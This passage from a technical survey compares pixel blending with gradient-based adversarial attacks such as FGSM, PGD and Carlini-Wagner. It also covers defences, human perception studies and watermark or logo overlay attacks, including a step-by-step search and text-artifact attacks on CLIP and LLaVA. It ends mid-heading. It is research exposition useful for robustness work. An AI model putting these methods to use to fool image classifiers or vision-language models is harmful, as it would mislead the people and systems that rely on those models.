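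If the constant $c$ is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so the attacker searches for the smallest $c$ that works. To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner write each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimiser adjust $v$. They then round the result to whole brightness levels and, if the rounding undoes the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

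"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven versions of the objective function $f$ on MNIST. The best did about three times as well as the worst, the cross-entropy loss used in FGSM and PGD.

### Why a gradient step needs less change than a blend

In the toy classifier, a blend also has to change the image more than a gradient perturbation does to change the label. If the ship picture has the values 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60, its gap is +0.3 and the label changes at α = 0.5, where the blend is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 from the source. Moving straight along the gradient of the gap reaches the same boundary at a distance of 0.040, less than a fifth as far.

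This is the factor 1/cos θ that applies to any linear classifier. Here cos θ is 0.175, so the blend has to go 5.7 times as far. For a real network, the comparison holds only to first order, meaning for changes so small that the gradient stays nearly constant. If $g$ is the gradient of the target-minus-source logit gap at the source image, a blend changes the gap by

$$\Delta G_{\text{blend}} \approx \alpha\, g\cdot(t-s) = \alpha\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert t-s\rVert\cos\theta$$

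A gradient step of the same length points along $g$, so its effect is the same product without the cosine. FGSM is slightly less efficient than a gradient step of the same ℓ2 length, with about 80% of the effect if the gradient's entries are normally distributed.

For a random direction among $n$ pixel values, cos θ averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.036 for MNIST, 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and $1/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0026$ for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. When cos θ is negative, a faint blend at first makes the target label less likely. Trying many target images helps only a little, since for the photograph the best of a thousand random directions would have a cosine of about 0.008.

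These values illustrate the scale of the problem and were not measured on any network. The difference between two photographs is not a random direction, and the approximation breaks down long before a typical blend changes the label. At a cosine of 0.0026, a blend would have to go almost 400 times as far as a gradient step. If the gradient step needs an ℓ2 distance of 1, the blend would need a distance of almost 400, which is three times the typical distance between two photographs, even though the blend already becomes the ship photograph at α = 1.

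An ImageNet result from Carlini and Wagner gives a rough estimate of the real ratio. Their attack needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.96 to reach a random target label on 299 × 299 images. Two photographs of that size are about 174 apart, if they differ as much per pixel as smaller ones do. A blend that changes the label at α = 0.5 therefore moves the image about 90 times as far as their attack does, and one that changes it at α = 0.2 moves it about 36 times as far.

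The linear approximation holds fairly well over the short distance of a gradient attack. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its attacked version, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). The approximation gets worse over longer distances. Mądry and colleagues found that larger perturbations lined up less with the gradient at the source, and some successful ones even pointed partly against it. So cos θ can describe the start of a blend but cannot predict the crossing weight.

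### The original results

The first FGSM results came from untargeted attacks. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues report an error rate of 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, which is deeper. The maxout network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%. A similar network mislabelled 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 pixels were rescaled, so this ε is not comparable with those on the 0–1 scale. For ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues show a single photograph that GoogLeNet mislabelled after each pixel value changed by about one brightness level.

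Carlini and Wagner compared targeted attacks, which are harder. They used 1,000 images from each dataset, with small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. The table gives the average distance of successful attacks with randomly chosen target labels, and the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2 | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) |
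| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ∞ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| Repeated FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Single-step FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

Repeated FGSM is close to PGD but has no random start. The two stronger ℓ∞ attacks needed roughly two thirds of today's usual perturbation budget or less on every dataset. Single-step FGSM did badly even though Carlini and Wagner searched for the best ε for each image and set no upper limit. On ImageNet, it made the classifier mislabel every image, at an average ε of 0.004, but produced the chosen target label for only 2%. A larger step in the original direction evidently does not help once the gradient has changed.

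Some target labels are harder to reach than others. For the label that Inception v3 considered least likely, the ℓ2 attack needed an average distance of 2.22 instead of 0.96, though it still succeeded every time. At this image size, these distances correspond to blend weights of about 0.013 and 0.006, respectively.

Unlike a blend, these perturbations need not contain anything resembling the target. For each digit, Carlini and Wagner computed the smallest change that made the MNIST network classify a black image as that digit. None of the digits was recognisable in the resulting images.

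### Defences that hide the gradient

Carlini and Wagner developed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then trains a second the same way to reproduce the first one's probabilities. When the second network runs without the division, its logits are about 100 times larger than normal. Softmax then gives one label a probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient often rounds to zero.

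An attack that relies on this gradient cannot find a direction in which to change the image. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses the logits instead and succeeded on every image, but it needed larger changes, with the average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.33 to 0.60. A blend uses no gradient, so hiding the gradient would not stop it either.

### Adversarial training

Training the network on attacked images with their correct labels is a more durable defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave FGSM images and ordinary images equal weight in training, their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

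Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and wrote the aim as a single problem:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(W, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the change δ that most increases the loss on the true label $y$. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the network's weights $W$ to lower that loss on average. Against the strongest attacks tested, the resulting networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Networks needed considerably more capacity to resist these attacks than to label ordinary images.

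Accuracy under attack depends on how much effort the tester puts into the attack, so researchers now mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images without an attack, 29 under ordinary PGD at 8/255, and 26 under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Their ranking, RobustBench, excludes networks that have mostly zero gradients, produce random output or run an optimisation for each image, because such designs often defeat gradient attacks without being more robust.

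The 2020 edition of RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAttack reduced this to 0.00% with perturbations limited to either 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in ℓ2 norm. Later researchers treat the vulnerability of ordinary networks as settled. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman et al., 2025), for example, focuses on adversarially trained networks because existing attacks easily break undefended ones.

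### The most robust networks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The table shows the most robust network in each ranking. The last column is the share of initially correct labels that AutoAttack changes.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
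| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

All four networks date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on RobustBench. Progress has still been substantial. The 2020 leaderboard lists a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% and its best entry at 65.87%, both at 8/255. But robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design, by an average of about 8 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 for ImageNet.

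The budgets allow blend weights of only about 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on ImageNet, so these results provide almost no evidence of robustness to a blend with a weight of 0.3. The closest evidence is a test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, which resembles blending in a pale, featureless picture. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of the images correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three adversarially trained networks. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average over many kinds of image damage. Still, a network can resist small computed perturbations and be less accurate than an ordinary one when a large, smooth change covers the whole picture.

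### Success rates alongside similarity scores

Nafi and colleagues report both how well their attack works and how similar the attacked images look to the originals, which AutoAttack figures do not include. Their method, DASH, runs ten gradient attacks on an image, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner, and takes a weighted average of the results. It then repeats this on the averaged image, using three stages in the main tests. The weights are trained to lower the true label's probability and raise SSIM, a measure of image similarity. DASH is therefore also a form of blending, but it combines attacked versions of one picture, so no second subject appears.

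All the tests were untargeted and used 1,000 images per dataset and seven adversarially trained networks. Nafi and colleagues also passed the attacked images through four defences before classification: JPEG compression, a smoothing filter, a neural network that removes perturbations, and a combination of simple filters. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 network by Cui and colleagues (2024). The average covers the undefended case and all four defences. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better.

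| Attack | Success, no added defence | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 78.7% | 0.954 | 0.021 | 51.4 |
| AutoAttack | 78.4% | 71.0% | 0.869 | 0.027 | 56.7 |
| DiffAttack | 82.8% | 82.7% | 0.814 | 0.040 | 58.2 |
| AdvAD | 66.8% | 62.5% | 0.831 | 0.027 | 51.0 |
| DASH | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.932 | 0.016 | 50.9 |

DiffAttack and AdvAD use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to make less visible changes. Across the seven networks, DASH's average success rate ranged from 97.0% to 99.8%, and its SSIM ranged from 0.929 to 0.965. Its success rate was lowest on ImageNet, against a network by Salman and colleagues (2020). Against this network, DASH had an SSIM of 0.965, while the Carlini and Wagner attack had a higher SSIM, 0.978, but an average success rate of 85.0%.

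These rates are compatible with the much better accuracies on RobustBench because the budgets differ. Nafi and colleagues tried several settings for each rival attack and kept the best. In DASH, the ℓ∞ attacks have a budget of 7/255, but each stage starts from the output of the one before. If each budget applies relative to that stage's starting image, three stages could move a pixel by up to 21/255. The Carlini and Wagner attack has no ℓ∞ limit.

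Adding a second stage raised the attack's average success on a CIFAR-100 network from 51.9% to 99.5% and lowered the SSIM from 0.985 to 0.946. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps the attack escape poor local solutions. The larger change to the image, reflected in the lower SSIM, may also have contributed. Averaging may weaken a single-stage attack, since Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is lower halfway between two attacked versions of an image than at either version.

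The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded much less often against the added defences because it stops as soon as the label changes. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, JPEG compression alone cut its success rate from 99.8% to 67.7%, while DASH's stayed at 99.8%. DASH keeps lowering the true label's probability after the label has changed, which leaves a margin that compression does not remove.

The supplement to *DASH* applies the same averaging to four black-box attacks, which send queries to the network instead of using its gradients. Against a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the combination succeeded on 97.8% and 98.2% of images, with SSIM scores of 0.959 and 0.976. These attacks were much more fragile, and their success rates fell to 33.0% and 48.7% after the perturbation-removing network processed the images.

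## What people see in blends and in gradient perturbations

Distances and SSIM scores only estimate what viewers will see, while experiments with people measure it directly. Viewers either name what a picture shows (a category test) or judge whether anything has changed (a detection test). The results can differ, because a viewer may notice a faint ship overlaid on a dog and still answer "dog". An attack needs to pass only a category test if the source image just has to stay recognisable, but it needs to pass both tests if the change has to go unnoticed.

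### Blends and gradient perturbations at the same budget

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how people categorize both blends and gradient-perturbed images. They recruited 119 people online and used ImageNet photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and viewers then had unlimited time to choose one of nine labelled buttons. The researchers also mixed in plain blue circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

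The researchers generated the gradient perturbations by running PGD on four versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For comparison, the researchers blended each source image with a random photograph from the target category and scaled the change down to fit the same budget, which is equivalent to lowering α.

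*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* concentrates on budgets up to 30. Its supplement explains this limit with a test on random noise, in which viewers mislabelled 13.4% of pictures with noise of that size, against 11.6% of unaltered ones. The median distance between two photographs in the set was about 132, so a budget of 30 allows a typical blend weight of 0.23.

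At that budget, the guides trained with budgets of 3 and 10 moved about 60% of answers to the target category, where random guessing would give about 11%. The guide trained with a budget of 1 was less effective, and the ordinary network's perturbations had no targeted effect. With blends, people chose the target category as often as they did with unaltered photographs. This rate is well below 11% because people who recognize the object seldom guess. If their 11.6% of errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each would get about 1.5% of answers.

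The 60% is also a stronger result than a comparison with random guessing suggests, because the source image's own category was always one of the answer buttons. The effect was nearly as strong on photographs from the internet and social media (55%). When the aim was only to make people not choose the correct category, the guide trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of answers.

Gaziv and colleagues wanted to change what people see, but an attacker usually wants people to see the same thing as before. If most viewers call the altered dog a fish, a classifier that labels it "fish" has hardly made a mistake. For an attacker, the ordinary network's perturbations are therefore the best of the three, because people still see the dog. They also need a budget far smaller than 30, which is about ten times the usual budget at this image size.

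Blends also pass the category test, but at a weight of 0.23 most classifiers would probably still report the source label. Crossing weights should average roughly 0.5, which a typical pair reaches only at a distance of about 65, beyond the paper's largest budget of 50. The target images were also chosen at random rather than for low crossing weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people see in a typical blend that fools a classifier.

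One figure in the paper seems to contradict the flat result for blends. Gaziv and colleagues rank the methods by the budget at which more than 10% of answers first move to the target category, and score blending at 47 and the best guide at 9. They describe the scale as 100 steps between budgets of 0 and 30, so blends would pass the 10% mark at a budget of about 14. But another guide scores 196, which is impossible on that scale, so the scores are hard to use.

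The design also cannot show whether viewers noticed the second photograph. They could give only one answer, so someone who saw a dog with a faint fish over it would presumably choose "dog", as would someone who saw only the dog. Viewers might also notice more with a longer look. The researchers varied the viewing time, from 17 to 800 milliseconds, only for untargeted gradient perturbations, and those results were largely stable.

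### Why some gradient perturbations look like objects

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation for the difference between the guides. It starts from a simple model with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One alone is almost useless, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on this mean. An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.08 in the wrong direction, which is tiny compared with the feature's standard deviation. The mean moves from 0.04 to −0.04, and the classifier is almost always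 wrong.

Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features and use the strong one. The classifier is then right only 95% of the time, but no shift smaller than 1 can fool it, because the attacker has to reverse the strong feature that distinguishes the two classes.

In this model, accuracy and robustness conflict. If a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under this attack is at most

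$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is how often the strong feature is right. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

Real photographs do not divide so neatly into strong and weak features, but the networks behaved much as the model predicts. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with budgets far above those used in training: an ℓ2 distance of 4 instead of 1.5 on MNIST, 4.7 instead of 0.314 on CIFAR-10, and 40 instead of 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. With ordinary networks, this produced noisy versions of the source image, while with adversarially trained networks it often produced pictures that could pass for another class. The researchers judged example pictures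 themselves, but Gaziv and colleagues later found the same contrast with viewers.

Tsipras and colleagues also blended source images with these altered versions. Each blend is the source image with the same perturbation at a lower strength, and the blends change smoothly from one class to another. Because the source and altered images share a layout, their blends lack the second outline that appears when an attacker blends two unrelated photographs.

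### How far people and networks agree

If people and networks use similar features, people should be able to guess the labels that networks give to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that they can. Most of their experiments used "fooling" images, patterns that a network confidently labels as an object although they don't look like one. In two of the experiments, viewers picked a label from a list of 48, and about 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

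In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and disagreed. The 90% is the share of viewers who matched the network on at least 2 of 48 images. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. The average viewer matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 viewers matched it on as many as half.

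Dujmović and colleagues then varied the three alternatives offered beside the network's label. When the alternatives were random, viewers agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also suited the picture's colours or shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For an orange curve that the network called "volcano", for example, these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Viewers seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels. Agreement was no better than chance on static-like patterns that the researchers made themselves.

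This does not refute the 60% result, because Dujmović and colleagues used fooling images from standard networks, and Gaziv and colleagues also found no targeted effect with an ordinary network. But the criticism does limit how much one can conclude from a choice between nine very different animals. A viewer who glimpses something like a fin can choose "fish" without seeing a convincing fish. Agreement might have been lower if "shark", "eel" and "dolphin" had also been options.

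Small perturbations to ordinary pictures have only a weak effect on people. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports that the great majority of altered MNIST digits remained recognisable in a test with 349 people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for only about 63 milliseconds each, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns to interrupt visual processing, and had them choose between two labels. According to Dujmović and colleagues, the perturbations lowered accuracy by less than 10%, although networks confidently mislabelled the same pictures. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle perturbations influence people. People are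 therefore not immune to these perturbations, but they are much harder to fool than classifiers are.

### Noticing that something has changed

Detection tests measure how strong a change has to be before people see it, even if they still recognise the subject. Sen and colleagues asked viewers to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. The changes included FGSM and PGD patterns computed on Inception v3. On a photograph of a macaw, the median viewer noticed the PGD pattern at an ℓ2 distance of about 4.1, a typical change of two brightness levels per value. On a panda, viewers noticed the FGSM pattern at an average change of about four levels. Four levels is the usual ImageNet budget (4/255), so an attack that uses the whole budget at every pixel may be visible to someone who can compare the altered image with the original.

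An attack on an ordinary network doesn't have to use the whole budget. Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.96 to reach a random target label on the same network at the same image size. That is less than a quarter of the distance at which viewers noticed the PGD pattern on the macaw, though the images and the exact patterns differed.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested perturbations of about that size. They gave 50 people up to ten seconds to say whether two images were identical. For perturbations of size 1 (presumably in ℓ2), accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. The researchers designed these perturbations to disturb activity at recording sites in a part of the brain that supports object recognition, rather than to change a classifier's label.

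No published study appears to measure the blend weight at which people first notice a second photograph, but the macaw results allow a rough guess. Sen and colleagues tested the PGD pattern and a change that brightened every dark value and darkened every bright value by the same amount, which lowers contrast much as blending with grey does. Viewers noticed the contrast change at an ℓ2 distance of about 17.3, or 8.5 levels per value. Two photographs the size of the macaw image are about 174 apart, so the PGD threshold corresponds to a blend weight of 0.024 and the contrast threshold to 0.10.

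A faint photograph both lowers contrast and adds outlines, so its threshold may well lie between these two values. If so, people who can compare a blend with the original would notice the change long before α reaches 0.23, the weight at which participants in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues still gave the source category. But how visible a ghost image is must depend heavily on the pair of images, since a mast is easier to spot against a plain sky than against a forest.

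Detection also depends on whether the viewer can compare the image with the original. Sen and colleagues let people return to the original, which a person checking uploaded photographs usually can't do. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a more realistic test. Its 330 participants saw examples of perturbed and unperturbed images and then judged 50 images, some unaltered and others perturbed with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. The same design would work for blends, with blend weights in place of the ℓ∞ budgets.

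### Judging how much of each image is present

*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people see plain pixel blends the way mixup training labels them. Mixup gives a 50/50 blend of a dog and a ship the label "half dog, half ship". In one experiment, 81 people looked at blends of two CIFAR-10 images with weights of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. They knew which two categories were in each picture and estimated the share of each.

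The median estimate at 50/50 was about right. Over the whole range, the estimates formed an S-shaped curve, changing fastest near the middle. This fits older findings that people perceive differences across a category boundary more sharply than those within a category.

Judgments varied widely between pairs. On average, people judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and an equal blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. In another experiment, 70 people viewed a series of blends in steps of 0.1 and chose the one they thought others would most likely see as an even mix. For 101 of the 249 pairs, the average choice was at least 0.15 away from an equal blend in at least one version of the task.

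People therefore have something like a crossing weight, which varies between pairs as it does for classifiers. This could help an attacker, because if people see almost only the bird in an equal blend that a classifier labels "cat", the blend passes the category test at a weight that would normally be far too high. Collins and colleagues did not look for such pairs, and a person's crossing weight may be high for the same pairs as a classifier's. Their results also cannot give a detection threshold, because participants already knew every picture contained two categories.

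### What SSIM and LPIPS can say about blends

None of the measures that Sen and colleagues tested matched human detection. On the panda image, SSIM differed significantly between the FGSM pattern and the contrast-lowering change at the points where viewers just noticed them. The ℓ3 norm, a simple pixel norm that cubes the differences instead of squaring them, came closest but still varied considerably.

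SSIM's formula shows what it can register in a blend. Suppose that within one window the source and target images are uncorrelated. Leaving out the brightness term and the small constants, SSIM is then

$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\sigma_s^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations of the source and target in that window. The table gives the result for α = 0.23, beside the score for random noise that adds the same variance.

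| Window | Blend | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target equally textured | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Target's standard deviation five times the source's | 0.53 | 0.59 |

SSIM falls most where the source image is smooth, which is probably also where people notice a ghost image most easily. But noise and a faint ship get nearly the same score, so SSIM does not measure whether the added pattern is recognizable.

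LPIPS may do better, since it compares features from a network trained to recognise objects. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and human detection. In its test, people saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and answered "same" or "different". They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. However, the correlation compares averages for 21 combinations of attack and strength. LPIPS therefore ranks kinds of attack roughly by how often people notice them, but a single blend could still be much more visible than other images with the same LPIPS score.

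## Semi-transparent logos and patches

An attacker can also blend a second picture into only part of the source image. If $M$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 everywhere else, the result is

$$x = s + \alpha\,M\,(t - s)$$

A semi-transparent logo or patch changes only the pixels it covers. The same is true of visible watermarks, such as the logo a photo agency prints across its pictures. These watermarks are meant to be seen, unlike those hidden in an image's frequency bands, so a viewer who notices one has no particular reason to suspect an attack.

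### Searching for a position and an opacity

Jia and Cao (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, look for a position and an opacity at which an ordinary logo or line of text changes a classifier's label. Inside the logo's rectangle, they compute each pixel value as

$$G = \frac{A\,W + (255 - A)\,H}{255}$$

where $W$ is the logo's value, $H$ is the photograph's value and $A$ runs from 0 to 255. The blend weight is therefore α = A/255. The paper calls $A$ the transparency, although a higher value makes the logo more opaque. The search covers values of $A$ from 100 to 200, or α from 0.39 to 0.78. At A = 100, a logo value of 20 over a photograph value of 180 gives about 117.

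The attack is untargeted. A university logo contains no ship, so the search only lowers the probability of the true label. It adjusts just three numbers, two for the position and one for the opacity, while a gradient attack on a 224 × 224 photograph can adjust 150,528. The search has four steps:

1. Pick several random combinations of position and opacity as candidates.
2. Improve each candidate with a local search for nearby values that lower the true label's probability. Then make a small random jump, search locally again, and keep the new result if it is at least as good. Jia and Cao use three jumps.
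3. Cross each improved candidate with the one it came from, taking each of the three numbers from the improved version with a probability of 90%.
4. Keep the crossed version if it does at least as well as the original candidate, and go back to step 2. Stop when the true label's probability falls below a threshold, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Step 2 alone is a standard method called basin hopping. With the initial step size of 0.5, a jump usually moves the logo by less than a pixel, so most of the exploration probably comes from the random starting points in step 1.

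This is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's probabilities. Jia and Cao say it needs a small number of queries but don't give a count. Each candidate needs four local searches per round, and each search takes several queries, so the attack must take more than the ten or so queries needed to find a crossing weight by bisection.

### Success rates by size

The main tests used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and five networks: AlexNet, VGG19, SqueezeNet, ResNet-101 and Inception v3. Jia and Cao scaled five university logos and five logos of a multimedia conference to fit within a set fraction of each photograph's width and height. The table gives success rates averaged over the five networks.

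| Scale | Area covered by a square logo | University logos | Conference logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 44% | 97% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 92% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 11% | 79% | 68% |
| 1/4 | 6% | 69% | 60% |

The conference logos are two to three times as wide as high, so they cover less area at the same scale, which may explain their lower success rates. Text succeeded on 70% of images at font size 28 and 81% at size 40. Plain basin hopping did almost as well as the full search with large university logos (96%) but clearly worse with small ones (61%).

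Jia and Cao do not break these results down by opacity. The search could use any α in its range, but even the lowest, 0.39, leaves the logo plainly visible, so the experiment did not test faint logos.

Jia and Cao also compared the logos with other black-box attacks. On ResNet-101, the Stanford logo succeeded on 88% of images, averaged over the sizes. An attack that rotates and shifts the photograph succeeded on 52%, the boundary attack on 37% and an attack that changes a single pixel on 5%. The comparison favours the logos, since a single pixel is a far tighter limit than a quarter of the picture. The boundary attack starts with an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves it closer to the source, so its 37% must depend on some limit on distance or effort. They say only that they used Foolbox's default settings.

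### Does the logo just hide the object?

Covering part of a dog could change the label regardless of what the logo shows. At the largest size, a square logo covers 44% of the photograph and can supply up to 78% of each pixel value there. Testing a grey rectangle of the same size and opacity would show how much the covering alone contributes, but the paper doesn't include this control.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from photographs of faces, where the attack often succeeded without hiding the face. Jia and Cao attacked an Inception v1 network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a face dataset, and restricted the logo to the areas on either side of the face. The MIT logo succeeded on 62% of images at a scale of 1/4 and on 54% at a scale of 1/8, where a square logo covers less than 2% of the picture.

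A smaller test, on 30 photographs, is less convincing. Jia and Cao placed watermarks at positions found by the search and at ordinary positions, then measured how much each changed the internal activations of VGG16. Watermarks at the positions found by the search changed the top layer much more. But the search selects positions that change the network's output, so the top layer would probably change more at those positions whatever the cause.

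### Defences against logos

Methods for cleaning up gradient perturbations do little against a logo. Jia and Cao passed attacked images through JPEG compression and two neural networks that clean images. Between 82% and 100% of the logo attacks still worked, apparently counting only those that had worked before cleaning, compared with 8% to 36% for the boundary attack. A logo is a large, coherent shape, and a filter that removed it would also have to remove real objects.

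Retraining a network on watermarked images helped only against the watermark used in training. Before retraining, attacks on ResNet-101 using the 2020 conference logo at a scale of 1/4 succeeded on 60% of images.

| Watermark used in retraining | Success rate of the conference logo |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The same conference logo | 43% |
| MIT logo | 74% |
| Red text | 72% |

Training on one watermark thus made the network more vulnerable to another. Jia and Cao did not try training on many different logos at once, which seems the obvious next step.

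### Visible but unsuspicious

A visible watermark is meant to be seen, so it fails a test of whether viewers can detect a change to the image. It can still serve an attacker if viewers take it for a copyright mark and correctly recognise what the image shows. The person adding it does not have to be malicious. Jia and Cao suggest that people could add such a mark to their own photographs both to claim ownership and to stop software from recognising the contents.

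Norm budgets are of little use for judging this kind of attack. Where the logo and the photograph differ most, the logo can change a pixel value by 100 to 200 brightness levels, which is 25 to 50 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Its ℓ2 distance is also large. If a square logo at a scale of 1/4 differs from a 224 × 224 photograph as much per pixel as a second photograph would, the distance is about 13 to 25, the same as for static that changes every value by 8 to 17 levels. Viewers in the tests by Sen and colleagues noticed gradient patterns at two to four levels. They would notice the logo too, but they would probably see it as an ordinary logo, whereas static would probably look like damage to the image.

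A budget stands in for the requirement that nobody should notice the change. Without that requirement, the attacker still has to keep the subject recognisable and put the logo where people expect one, at an opacity they are used to. The main search only caps opacity, so it could place a conference logo across the dog's face.

Jia and Cao assert that watermarks do not arouse suspicion, but they did not test this on viewers. Their most plausible version keeps television station logos in the upper right corner. They show eight successful examples but report no success rate. Four of the eight involve very similar classes, such as minibus and minivan or standard poodle and miniature poodle. Such errors count as full successes for an untargeted attack, though they would rarely be useful to an attacker.

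### Overlays that favour one label

A logo or piece of text can push a classifier towards a particular label if the two often appeared together in training. Chinese watermarks, for example, are common on ImageNet's carton photographs. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added random strings of seven characters to 998 ImageNet photographs and recorded the class scores of 20 networks. Chinese characters tended to raise the scores for "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects, mostly on classes that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

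The researchers measured how reliably each score separated watermarked images from clean ones, not how often "carton" became the top label. Watermarks can still affect labels substantially. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced ImageNet-W, a test set for measuring how much networks rely on watermarks. Bykov and colleagues cite its finding that transparent Chinese watermarks lower accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 10.6%. The watermarks cause this drop without any search for the best position.

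In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) turned such associations into a targeted attack on CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA, which learn from images paired with text. They collected 87,000 logos and pieces of text from a large set of captioned web images, excluding any text that spelled a class name. They pasted each candidate at random positions on images from other classes, kept those that most often produced the target label, and then looked for the best position.

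Some results are easy to explain, such as the text "Retirement" for the label "senior". In other cases the text only resembles the label, as with "Small" for "smiling". Text worked best, with success rates reaching 90%, or nearly 100% when the researchers combined it with a logo. However, some tasks have only two labels, such as smiling or frowning, so any wrong label is also the target label.

Qraitem and colleagues also controlled for occlusion, which *Adv-watermark* does not. They masked the region where the logo would go and counted an image only if the model still labelled it correctly, so any success had to come from the logo's content.

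### How much opacity matters

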